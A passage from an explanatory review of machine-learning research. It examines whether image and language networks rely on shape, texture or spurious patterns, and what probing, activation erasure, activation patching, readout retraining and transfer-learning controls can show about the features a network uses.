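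In the main experiment, 20 people and 12 networks classified 800 photographs into the same 16 categories as before. People now chose from an alphabetical list of names, with a "not clear" button. Shuffling the cells of a 3-by-3 grid tested global shape, because it breaks up the outline but leaves large parts intact. Shuffling the cells of a 6-by-6 grid tested local shape. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

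| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet, a CNN | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

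Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent bias towards texture and rely mainly on local shape, though newer training can reduce this reliance. The EfficientNet row shows that a modern design alone is not enough to reduce it. When they suppressed two kinds of pattern at once, a ResNet50 did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. Redundancy therefore doesn't seem to hide a stronger reliance on texture than on shape, at least with these methods.

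Part of the disagreement is about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues count an image region as texture if its statistics are the same throughout, so a texture can contain small shapes, such as bottles. Burgert and colleagues restrict texture to repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the form of an object's parts as local shape. A network that recognized elephants by the folds in their skin could reasonably be described as relying on either texture or local shape. Both groups report that networks depend less on the overall outline than one might expect. The basic ResNet50 lost slightly less accuracy without global shape than without texture.

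The results are also compatible in the same way as the two results for the c-and-s network. A ResNet-50 could follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still recognize objects by shape when the texture is faint. Geirhos and colleagues' own figures fit this. Smoothing the texture away left the basic ResNet50 with 80% of its accuracy, but replacing it with the texture of a random painting reduced accuracy much more. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet had the right class among its top five guesses for 92.9% of ordinary images but only 16.4% of stylized ones. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized images reached 79.0% on them, so they still contained information about the class. The comparison between smoothing and replacing texture is rough, since the stylized test used 1,000 classes instead of 16 and style transfer also distorts contours, but it resembles the difference between setting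 s to 0 and replacing it at random.

### Medical and satellite images

Suppressing a pattern doesn't require hybrid images, so it also works where combining the shape of one class with the texture of another would make little sense. Burgert and colleagues trained a separate ResNet50 from scratch on each of ten datasets, five of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images.

On medical images, removing colour usually reduced performance substantially, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Removing texture reduced performance moderately on tissue and blood-cell images and only a little on images of retinas and skin. On satellite and aerial images, removing texture reduced performance substantially in all five collections, and removing colour also reduced it. Shuffling patches had a smaller effect on these images than on everyday photographs.

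These differences may reflect the tasks more than the networks. Farmland looks like a texture from above, so any classifier would struggle to identify it with the texture removed. The starting weights did have some effect, though. Networks that started from ImageNet weights and were fine-tuned on the satellite and aerial images lost up to 7% more accuracy than networks trained from scratch when patches were shuffled, but up to 20% less when texture or colour was removed.

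### Checks on the suppression test

Burgert and colleagues chose most of their 800 photographs because an ImageNet-trained ResNet50 classified them most confidently. Such photographs probably contain several patterns that indicate the same class, so removing one pattern may reduce accuracy less than it would on typical photographs. As a check, they repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Removing local shape still reduced accuracy more than removing texture in 88% of classes. The average class lost 76% of its accuracy without local shape and 38% without texture, compared with a 20% loss without texture in the original test. The choice of photographs may not fully explain the larger loss without texture, because telling apart 1,000 classes is also harder.

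The scoring rule counted an answer only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. Using the highest-scoring category instead raised the basic ResNet50's score from 28% to 36% without local shape and from 80% to 84% without texture. The ranking again stayed the same.

A more serious problem is that shuffling patches adds false edges where the patches meet. To measure their effect, the researchers copied thin strips from the patch boundaries of a shuffled image and pasted them onto the original.

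| Share of original accuracy | 4-by-4 grid, edges only | 4-by-4 grid, shuffled | 8-by-8 grid, edges only | 8-by-8 grid, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, basic training | 81% | 55% | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet50, newer training | 87% | 84% | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 96% | 86% | 91% | 35% |

They conclude correctly that the false edges alone do not explain the losses. But on the finer grid, the edges alone lowered the basic ResNet50's performance by 46 percentage points, about half the drop from full shuffling. For the newer ResNet50, the drop from the edges alone was about two thirds of the drop from full shuffling. Some of this reflects a real loss of shape, as Burgert and colleagues point out, because the strips also interrupt the object's own contours. Even so, 28% probably overstates how much the basic ResNet50 relies on local shape.

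The false edges also affect the finding about newer training methods. Many of these methods include CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and so gets a network used to sharp artificial edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between training and test images may affect their results. As far as they could establish the training settings, the eight networks that used CutMix kept 44% to 76% of their accuracy without local shape, and the four that did not kept 22% to 42%. The networks differ in many other ways, but some of the apparent gain may come from getting used to cut edges rather than from relying less on local shape.

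Kim and colleagues also tried the Burgert test on ResNet-50s whose training was meant to make them rely more on shape. The test showed either no change or a shift towards texture. They take this as evidence against the test, though that assumes the training had its intended effect.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the most direct reply in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They point out that accuracy depends both on what the network relies on and on how much useful information an alteration removes. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Equalizing those measures would not solve the problem, because they compare edges position by position. Moving a whole picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the shape measures but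 leaves the object recognizable.

Jiang and colleagues instead measured how well the 16 categories remain separated. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and computed J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

damage = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

Researchers disrupted shape with a smooth warp instead of shuffling, because the warp adds no cut edges, and suppressed texture with Gaussian blur. At equal damage, all five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur than under the warp, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

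This reverses Burgert and colleagues' ranking, but Jiang and colleagues changed the operations as well as matching their strength. Gaussian blur removes more shape than the bilateral filter does, so some of the accuracy lost under blur may be due to lost shape. A warped bird still has much of its outline and all of its parts. If the hand-designed measurements overstate the damage from warping, the networks will seem to depend on shape less than they do. Jiang and colleagues also fitted the space in which they compute J to the same 800 unaltered pictures that serve as the baseline, which probably exaggerates how well separated those pictures are. They say that their conclusion depends on the operations, the models, the dataset and the measurements. For ordinary photographs, then, whether networks appear to rely more on shape or on texture still depends on how one removes each of them.

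## What a network's features carry and what its output uses

Premise 5 is that, to do its task, a network uses the information its features carry. Testing it requires measuring, in the same network, both what the features carry and what the output depends on. Besides altering the input, researchers can use a linear probe to read a property from the network's activations, then erase or swap activations to see whether the output changes.

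### A linear probe and frozen transfer are the same operation

To probe a network for a property, such as whether a picture shows water or land, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Freeze the network's weights.
2. Run inputs with known values of the property through the network, and record the activations e(x) at one layer.
3. Train a linear model l to predict the property from these activations.
4. Measure the accuracy of l(e(x)) on inputs that played no part in training l.

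Frozen transfer with a linear readout follows the same four steps as probing, applied to the last layer before the readout. The property being probed is the label of task B, and the aim is a useful classifier rather than a measurement. If frozen transfer succeeds, it has therefore also successfully probed for whatever B requires.

Neither procedure uses the original readout h. The network outputs h(e(x)), while the probe outputs l(e(x)). If two networks have the same features but different readouts, every probe gives the same result on both, even if only one network's output depends on a given pattern.

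In the c-and-s network, the original readout had weights of 0.2 and 1.0, and the answer always followed s. Suppose we discard that readout and train a new one on cases where s is unrelated to the label. The new readout can settle on weights of 1 and 0:

answer = sign(1c + 0s)

The new readout scores 100%, including on the inputs where c and s disagree, all of which the original network got wrong. The features haven't changed. We would also get 100% if the original weights had been 0 and 1, so that c had no effect, or 1 and 0, so that c decided every answer. We therefore can't tell from the new readout's score which weights the original network used.

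### What the probe learns by itself

A probe is a trained model too, so its accuracy may partly reflect what it learned from its own training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They used ELMo, a language model that turns each word in a sentence into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then invented a control task by drawing a random label for each word in the vocabulary. A word kept its label wherever it occurred, so a probe could learn the control task only by identifying each word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

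selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task but 21.6 points better at memorizing. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make words easier to tell apart.

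*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, which rewards memorization. The objection seems fair, since a probe with low selectivity may be good at memorizing and still have found parts of speech in the features. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, based on how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. This counts the probe's complexity as well as its errors, and the paper reports that it avoids the tuning that selectivity requires.

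The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommends control tasks. A control has to preserve whatever shortcut the probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

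In frozen transfer, memorization is less of a worry if the test images are new, because images don't recur as words do. But the new readout can combine features in ways the original network never did. In the earlier example of the lit object, the readout could subtract the brightness of the lighting to recover the object's own brightness.

### Properties that the training task never needed

A successful probe would be decent evidence that a network uses a feature if networks kept only what their tasks required. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether they do, using natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help a model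 on this task, because it never varied. They trained one set of models on these pairs and another on the same number of pairs drawn from the whole collection, then probed both sets of models for tense.

In a model that averages its activations over the words of a sentence, the probe identified tense 82.8% of the time after training on past-tense sentences and 82.9% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. The same comparison for whether the subject was singular gave 78.8% and 79.5%. The probe found each property almost equally well whether or not training required it.

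Much of the information came from the word embeddings the models started with, which are lists of numbers for each word learned in earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead and trained on the full collection, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Information in bird classifiers that start from ImageNet weights may likewise come from the earlier training.

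Probes could detect tense somewhat above chance in the models trained only on past-tense pairs, even when those models had random embeddings. In an artificial task, the researchers also inserted an irrelevant letter into half the strings at random. Probes could detect the letter, though less well in networks with fewer units. Smaller networks may be more likely to discard information the task doesn't require because they have less spare capacity.

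These experiments show that a network's features can carry a property that wasn't useful for the training task. They don't measure whether the models' outputs depended on tense anyway.

### Erasing a property from the activations

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erase a property from a network's activations and run the rest of the network on what remains. They do this in three steps:

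1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove from every activation vector its component along the directions the probe uses. For a single direction w, this turns e into e − (w·e / w·w)w.
3. Train a new probe on the result, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common value.

They applied this to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, just before the layer that predicts the word, where BERT has 768 activations per word. In the main test the word was visible in the input, so the unaltered network predicted 94% of words correctly. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

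| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Accuracy of guessing the commonest value | Directions removed | Words right after erasure | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
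| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Erasing part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, which suggests that BERT uses it here. The activations also carry information about where phrases start and end, well above chance, but erasing it didn't reduce accuracy. This violates premise 5 in a trained network, at least at this layer. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may use phrase boundaries before the layer they tested.

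The result also depends on whether the word is hidden, as it was in BERT's training. With the word hidden, BERT's accuracy was about 57% before anything was erased. Erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing information at random lowered it by 0.4. So BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries in the task it was trained on.

To erase grammatical relations, the procedure removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones lowered accuracy nearly as much. In a further control, the researchers gave the network the true value of the erased property and retrained the last layer. Accuracy returned to between 92.7% and 97.3% for the other properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing them had removed other information as well.

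Passing both controls doesn't guarantee that the network used the erased property. Suppose we erase c from the c-and-s network using its training cases, where c and s agree 95% of the time. After a probe finds c and we remove it, s still predicts c with 95% accuracy, so the procedure removes s as well. The sum is now 0, so the network can only guess, and its accuracy drops from 95% to 50%. We would wrongly conclude that it relied on c.

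The control of removing two random directions would not reveal the mistake if the network had hundreds of other features, because the removal would do little damage. Giving back the true value of c and retraining would not reveal it either, because c equals the label and would restore the accuracy. We would avoid the mistake by running the erasure on cases where c and s are unrelated. The procedure would then stop after removing c, and the network's answers would stay the same.

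Newer methods remove less. Mean projection, for example, removes only the direction between the two groups' average activations. In the training cases, the average of (c, s) is (1, 0.9) when c is +1 and (−1, −0.9) when c is −1. Removing that direction leaves a multiple of s − 0.9c, which always has the same sign as s, so the network's answers don't change. But that sign matches c 95% of the time, so much of the information about c remains. As long as the two patterns are correlated, we can't remove everything that predicts c and also keep s.

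*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the repeated-probe method with mean projection and LEACE, another method that tries to change the activations as little as possible. In two of three cases, random removal hurt the network more than the repeated-probe method did, which makes that method's results hard to interpret. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE.

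*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures the trade-off. It scores an intervention on completeness (C), how fully it changes the target property, and on selectivity (S), which here means how little it changes other properties. Reliability is their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S). An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but poor completeness, so its reliability is low. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) used these scores to compare four methods on two language models. Its own method reached perfect completeness and was the most reliable on most of the tests. But all of these scores come from separate probes, so damage to a property that the probes miss won't be counted.

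### Swapping activations between inputs

Instead of erasing a property, researchers can replace some of a network's activations with those from another input. This is called activation patching. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, describes the usual procedure. One runs the model on a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest, and on a corrupted version of the prompt. One then runs the corrupted prompt again with chosen activations copied from the clean run, and measures how far the output returns to its clean value:

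faithfulness = (ℓ patched − ℓ corrupted) / (ℓ clean − ℓ corrupted)

Here ℓ is a score that the model computes for its output, and in the c-and-s network we can use the sum. Suppose the clean input has c = s = +1, with a sum of 1.2, and the corrupted input has c = s = −1, with a sum of −1.2. Copying the clean value of c into the corrupted run gives a sum of 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, a faithfulness of 0.17. Copying s instead gives 0.8, a faithfulness of 0.83, and only this copy changes the answer.

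The scores depend on the choice of inputs. If the corrupted input differs from the clean one only in c, then copying c has a faithfulness of 1 and copying s has a faithfulness of 0. A score therefore measures how much a component contributes to the difference between two particular inputs, and that difference may matter little on the task as a whole.

Swapping can also create combinations of activations that no ordinary input produces, which raises the same doubt as deleting words from a text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds this across a wide range of methods and notes that some experiments multiply features by as much as 15. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews other problems, including that swapping activations along one direction can change the output through a normally dormant pathway, although researchers dispute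 how common this is. Another problem is that some methods first train a map from activations to the steps of a proposed algorithm, and a flexible enough map can match any network to any algorithm. The paper also tests ways of detecting misleading interventions, using cases where the truth is known, which earlier work lacked.

### Retraining only the readout on Waterbirds

With the Waterbirds dataset of waterbird and landbird pictures, researchers can directly compare what a network's features carry with what its output uses. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on this dataset. They measured its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and scene, and also tested it on pictures of birds against a plain grey background.

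| Training pictures | Worst group, ordinary test pictures | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Scene unrelated to bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Scene matches bird in 95% of pictures | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Scene always matches bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

These networks kept their original readouts, so the grey pictures are a suppression test. The networks behave much like the c-and-s network, which scores 100% when s is 0. They follow the scene when it conflicts with the bird, but can use the bird when there is no scene. The researchers also found that a network's scores for a picture are roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the scene alone, as in the c-and-s network.

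They then discarded the readout and trained a new one on a held-out set of pictures with equal numbers of all four combinations, a method they call deep feature reweighting. They did the same with photographs of faces (CelebA), sentence pairs (MultiNLI) and online comments (CivilComments).

| Task | Spurious pattern | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Scene | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
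| CelebA: blond or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Words such as "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments: toxic or not | Mentions of gender, race or religion | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

On Waterbirds, the new readout had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than Sagawa and colleagues' method, which reached 91.4% by training the whole network to do well on its worst group. Average accuracy fell because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, and in most training pictures the scene predicts the correct label.

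The features carried enough information about the bird to allow 92.9% accuracy in every group, but the network's own answers were only 74.9% accurate in the worst group. The stronger form of Premise 5, that the network answers by whatever relevant pattern it carries, is therefore false here. The network does use the bird in the weak sense, because it answers correctly from the bird alone when the background is grey.

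Waterbirds networks benefit from training on ImageNet. To test networks without it, the researchers stacked two small pictures, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top as the spurious pattern and a harder picture below as the relevant one. When the digit always matched the label, networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new readout still recovered the relevant pattern if the lower picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in only 99% or 95% of cases, a new readout did nearly as well as a network trained without the digit. A network can therefore fail to learn a relevant pattern, but in these tests that happened only when the spurious pattern always matched the label and the relevant one was much harder to learn.

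### Retraining the readout on ImageNet

Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the readout of an ImageNet network to sort objects into nine broad classes. A readout trained on ordinary photographs classified 92% of objects correctly when they appeared on a black background, and 86% when they appeared on randomly chosen backgrounds. Training the readout on pictures with mixed backgrounds improved both results, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

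Retraining only the readout was less effective at changing the preference for texture. Doing this to a ResNet-50 with Stylized-ImageNet raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on stylized images gave a shape bias of 81.4%, so the preference for texture can't lie in the readout alone.

Another network in the comparison was trained on both ordinary and stylized images, then again on ordinary ones. Its shape bias was 20.5%, about the same as the ordinary network's, yet Geirhos and colleagues had found that it transferred better to a new task. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that it had learned better features for shape but its readout still favoured texture. If so, the network transferred better even though the pattern that decided its answers had not changed.

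### Where good features come from

Izmailov and colleagues compared the features that different training methods produce by retraining the readout on each and measuring its accuracy. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, while Sagawa and colleagues' method reached 90.6%. With retrained readouts, the two scored 91.1% and 90.0%, so Sagawa and colleagues' method had mostly improved the readout. Across six datasets, no specialized method beat ordinary training by more than 1 or 2 percentage points after the readouts were retrained.

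The earlier training mattered much more. With a new readout, a ResNet-50 trained only on Waterbirds from random weights reached 56%, compared with 94% for one that started from ImageNet weights. Architecture also mattered. On most of the image datasets, networks with better average accuracy also did better on the worst group once they had new readouts. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, where new readouts often made little difference.

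An ImageNet network reached 88.2% on Waterbirds with only a new readout, and 92.9% when it was fine-tuned on Waterbirds before getting the new readout. A larger network, whose earlier training data included many of the same bird species, reached 94.0% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it. So most of the features a new readout uses in a Waterbirds classifier were there before the network was trained on Waterbirds. For this reason, Izmailov and colleagues advise against using the dataset as a main test of feature learning. On the other datasets, training on the task itself improved the features of every model they tried.

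### When training damages the relevant features

Training on a task can also make the features worse. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, argue that it depends on how noisy the relevant pattern is compared with the spurious one. Suppose the relevant pattern predicts the label with an error of variance η_c², the spurious pattern does so with variance η_s², and the errors are independent. A prediction that gives the relevant pattern a weight of α and the spurious one a weight of 1 − α has an error variance of

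α²η_c² + (1 − α)²η_s²

which is smallest when

α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

If the two patterns are equally noisy, each gets half the weight. If the relevant pattern has twice the typical error of the spurious one, its weight α is only 0.2.

A new readout could correct these weights if the network kept the patterns in separate features, but the network may combine them. Suppose the c-and-s network had a single feature, equal to 0.2c + 1.0s. A new linear readout could only rescale this feature and move the threshold. When s is unrelated to the label, the best threshold classifies 75% of inputs correctly. A nonlinear readout could recover c exactly, because the feature takes a different value for each of the four inputs.

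For a two-layer linear network with unlimited data, Ye and colleagues prove that if η_c is smaller than η_s, the error after long training and a new readout is at most 1 + η_c²/η_s² times the best possible. If η_c is larger, the error can exceed the best possible by a factor that grows with η_c²/η_s². The theory does not fully explain Waterbirds, because with no noise in the relevant pattern it gives α = 1, which implies that the trained network should ignore the scene, although real networks do use it.

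The prediction about noise held up in experiments. The researchers changed some of the Waterbirds labels so that up to 10% no longer matched the bird, while the share that didn't match the scene stayed at 5%. They compared new readouts on the ImageNet features before and after training on Waterbirds. With no wrong labels, the training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. With 6% wrong it lowered accuracy, and with 10% wrong it lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. On CelebA the benefit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5. When the researchers fixed a quarter of the features before training so that the labels couldn't affect them, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with 10% wrong labels was 92.4% instead of 87.6%. This supports the idea that ordinary training had degraded useful features.

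### Earlier layers can transfer better

All of these tests put the new readout on the last layer of features. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, also trained readouts on earlier layers and found that these often did better on data that differed from the training data. When the readouts were trained on the new kind of data, the best earlier layer in ResNets beat the last one by 1.6 to 16.8 percentage points on four datasets. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, gained at most 1.3 points and in one case lost 0.2.

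On Waterbirds, the earlier layer's advantage depended on the readout's training data. When that data included enough of the rare combinations, the last two layers were almost equal, at 93.9% and 94.0%. When the readout trained on the original pictures, where the scene usually matches the bird, worst-group accuracy was 79.4% from the last layer and 87.1% from the best earlier layer. On CelebA the difference was larger, 56.0% against 82.0%. These readouts never trained on balanced data, but Uselis and Oh chose the layer using a validation set with a different mix of groups.

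The last layer appears to separate unusual combinations in the test data from the training examples more than earlier layers do, so the choice of layer matters when interpreting frozen transfer. If a readout fails on the last layer, an earlier layer may still carry the pattern. A success on an early layer is even weaker evidence that the network uses the pattern than a success on the last layer, since later layers may discard what the readout found.

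### Frozen transfer as evidence

Frozen transfer can support step 4 of the argument from transfer (that the features carry R) but not step 6 (that the network relies on R for task A), because it discards the readout that produced the answers to A. Showing that training on A put R in the features also requires training the same kind of readout on the network's starting weights and comparing the results. On Waterbirds, the difference ranged from a gain of 4.7 points to a loss of 5.5.

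A new readout's failure to recover R can be better evidence about what the network uses than its success. If the network based its answers to task A on R, its original readout would already be a good linear probe for R, and a new readout trained on enough data should do about as well on similar inputs. So if the new readout can't recover R, the network probably didn't base its answers on R, although R may still have had a small influence, as c does in the mixed feature 0.2c + 1.0s. If the new readout succeeds, we can only tell whether R affected the network's answers by testing it with the original readout, for example by showing it birds on grey or on the wrong background.

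## What else can make fine-tuning on a new task succeed

People more often fine-tune a network than freeze its features. They judge the result by the gain from pretraining, which is how much better the network does on task B than a network of the same design that started from random weights. A gain shows that pretraining helped somehow. To conclude that the features already carried R, we also need premise 2, that B cannot be done well without R, and premise 3, that the network did not learn R during fine-tuning.

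Other explanations for success on B each have a control that would expose them.

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture gives useful features even without training | Freeze random weights and train only a readout | Pretrained features do no better |
| Pretraining left the weights at a good scale | Shuffle the pretrained weights, which keeps their distribution but destroys what they compute | Most of the gain remains |
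| B needs only simple features, such as edges and colours | Transfer only the early layers, or scramble the images | Most of the gain remains |
| The pretrained weights are a good place to start training | Train from random weights for much longer | The gain shrinks or disappears |
| A spurious pattern predicts the answer in both tasks | Test on cases of B where the pattern is unrelated to the answer | Accuracy falls sharply |
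| B's own data taught the network R | Freeze the features, or train on B from random weights | Frozen features do badly, or the new network does well |

### Weight scale and simple features

Networks train badly when their initial weights are much too large or too small, so pretrained weights might help just by being a sensible size. In 2019, Raghu and others gave networks for medical images random weights with the same statistics as pretrained ones. They found that gains from pretraining can come from good scaling rather than from reusable features (described in Li, Amini and colleagues, 2024, *Feature Reuse and Scaling*).

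Li and colleagues ran a similar control on protein language models, which learn to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. In 370 experiments, they trained models, most of them linear, to perform ten prediction tasks from frozen activations. They compared the pretrained features with features from the same architecture when its weights were random and when its pretrained weights were shuffled.

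On three tests of secondary structure (whether each amino acid belongs to a helix, a strand or a coil), the pretrained features beat both controls. They also improved with depth, model size and longer pretraining, as we would expect if the task reused complex features. Pretrained features also beat both controls on five other tasks, including predicting a protein's melting temperature and its location in the cell, but deeper layers and longer pretraining did not consistently help. The largest gains came in the first three to five layers, even in models with more than 30. These tasks seem to need only simple features that the models learned early.

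On the remaining two tasks, pretraining gave no advantage. On one, pretrained features beat a plain list of the amino acids but did not significantly beat features from a model with random weights, so comparing them with the plain list alone would have made the architecture's effect look like a benefit of pretraining. Model size was misleading in a similar way. Larger pretrained models did better on three of the five middle tasks, but on two of those three, larger untrained models improved in similar proportion.

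Li and colleagues concede that their cutoff for a consistent improvement, a rank correlation above 0.9, was arbitrary. Their shuffling control used frozen weights, so it tests whether a good distribution of weights produces useful features, but not whether it makes fine-tuning easier, which is the more plausible way for scale to help.

### How far up the network features stay general

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured transfer layer by layer. They randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of network A, froze them, added new layers with random weights on top, and trained those on B. As a control, they did the same with layers copied from network B, so that the task stayed the same.

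The ordinary network for B had an accuracy of 62.5%. Copying one or two layers from A gave almost the same accuracy, so the features in those layers were general enough for both tasks. Those in the first layer were mostly edge detectors and blobs of colour. Copying more layers reduced accuracy, but with three to five layers most of the loss also appeared in the control. The control's frozen layers came from a network already trained on B, so a lack of features needed for B can't explain its loss. Yosinski and colleagues conclude that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training, and that new upper layers could not relearn this adaptation. With six or seven copied layers, the control's accuracy recovered, and most of the remaining loss came from features specialized to A.

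A random split makes the two tasks very similar. ImageNet has 13 classes of cat, so each half contains about six or seven, and a feature that helps to recognize a tiger probably also helps with a leopard. The researchers therefore tried a second split, with man-made objects in one half and natural ones in the other. By the last copied layer, accuracy had dropped by 25%, compared with 8% for the random split. Features from the distant task still did better than frozen random weights, which gave near-chance accuracy once they filled three or more layers. The comparison may understate how well random weights can do, because training with three random layers failed to converge and other settings might have fixed that.

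### Scrambling the images

If a network gains from pretraining because it reuses shapes, destroying the shapes in B's images should remove the gain. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tested this in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* with networks pretrained on ImageNet. They used chest X-rays and three sets of pictures of everyday things: photographs, clip art and quick line drawings. Pretraining helped most on the photographs, which look most like ImageNet, but it also helped on the X-rays and the drawings.

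They then cut the pictures of everyday things into square blocks and shuffled the blocks, using smaller and smaller blocks until they were shuffling single pixels. At each size they trained one network from pretrained weights and one from random weights, and calculated the relative gain:

relative gain = (accuracy from pretrained weights − accuracy from random weights) / accuracy from pretrained weights

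On photographs and clip art, the relative gain in final accuracy shrank as the blocks got smaller, so some of the original gain came from reusing larger visual patterns. On the line drawings, the gain did not shrink. The pretrained networks also learned at a fairly steady speed at every block size, while networks that started with random weights learned much more slowly as the blocks shrank.

Scrambling images in single-pixel blocks removes all outlines and textures, so features for either can't explain any remaining benefit. Colour survives, though, and a unit that responds to it could still be useful. The researchers therefore added a condition that also moved values between the colour channels, leaving only the overall collection of pixel values. They attribute the benefit that remained to "low-level statistics", but well-scaled weights could produce the same result, and scrambling the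 images can't distinguish between these explanations.

### A good starting point for training

Neyshabur and colleagues also asked where training takes the weights. They took two trained networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂ and tested the networks on the straight line between them:

θ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, with λ running from 0 to 1

Networks with weights between those of two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights were never less accurate, and some did slightly better than either of the two. Accuracy did drop between two networks trained from random weights, even when both started from the same random values. The fine-tuned networks' weights were also closer together than those of the networks trained from random weights. This difference was much larger for photographs (a distance of 193 compared with 815) than for X-rays (200 compared with 255).

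Pretraining seems to put a network in a region of good solutions that fine-tuning does not leave. This explanation is hard to separate from feature reuse, because a network whose weights barely change also keeps much of what it computed before. Neyshabur and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks had features more similar to one another, and shared more mistakes, than networks trained from random weights.

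A good starting point can do more than save training time. Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from networks trained on A, then trained all the layers on B for 450,000 steps. These networks did 1.6% better on B than networks trained on B alone. Longer training does not explain the gain, because networks with layers copied from B trained for just as long in total and did not show it. The gain need not have come from any particular pattern learned from A, since the networks had also seen about 645,000 extra images.

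### Shared features matter more than similar data

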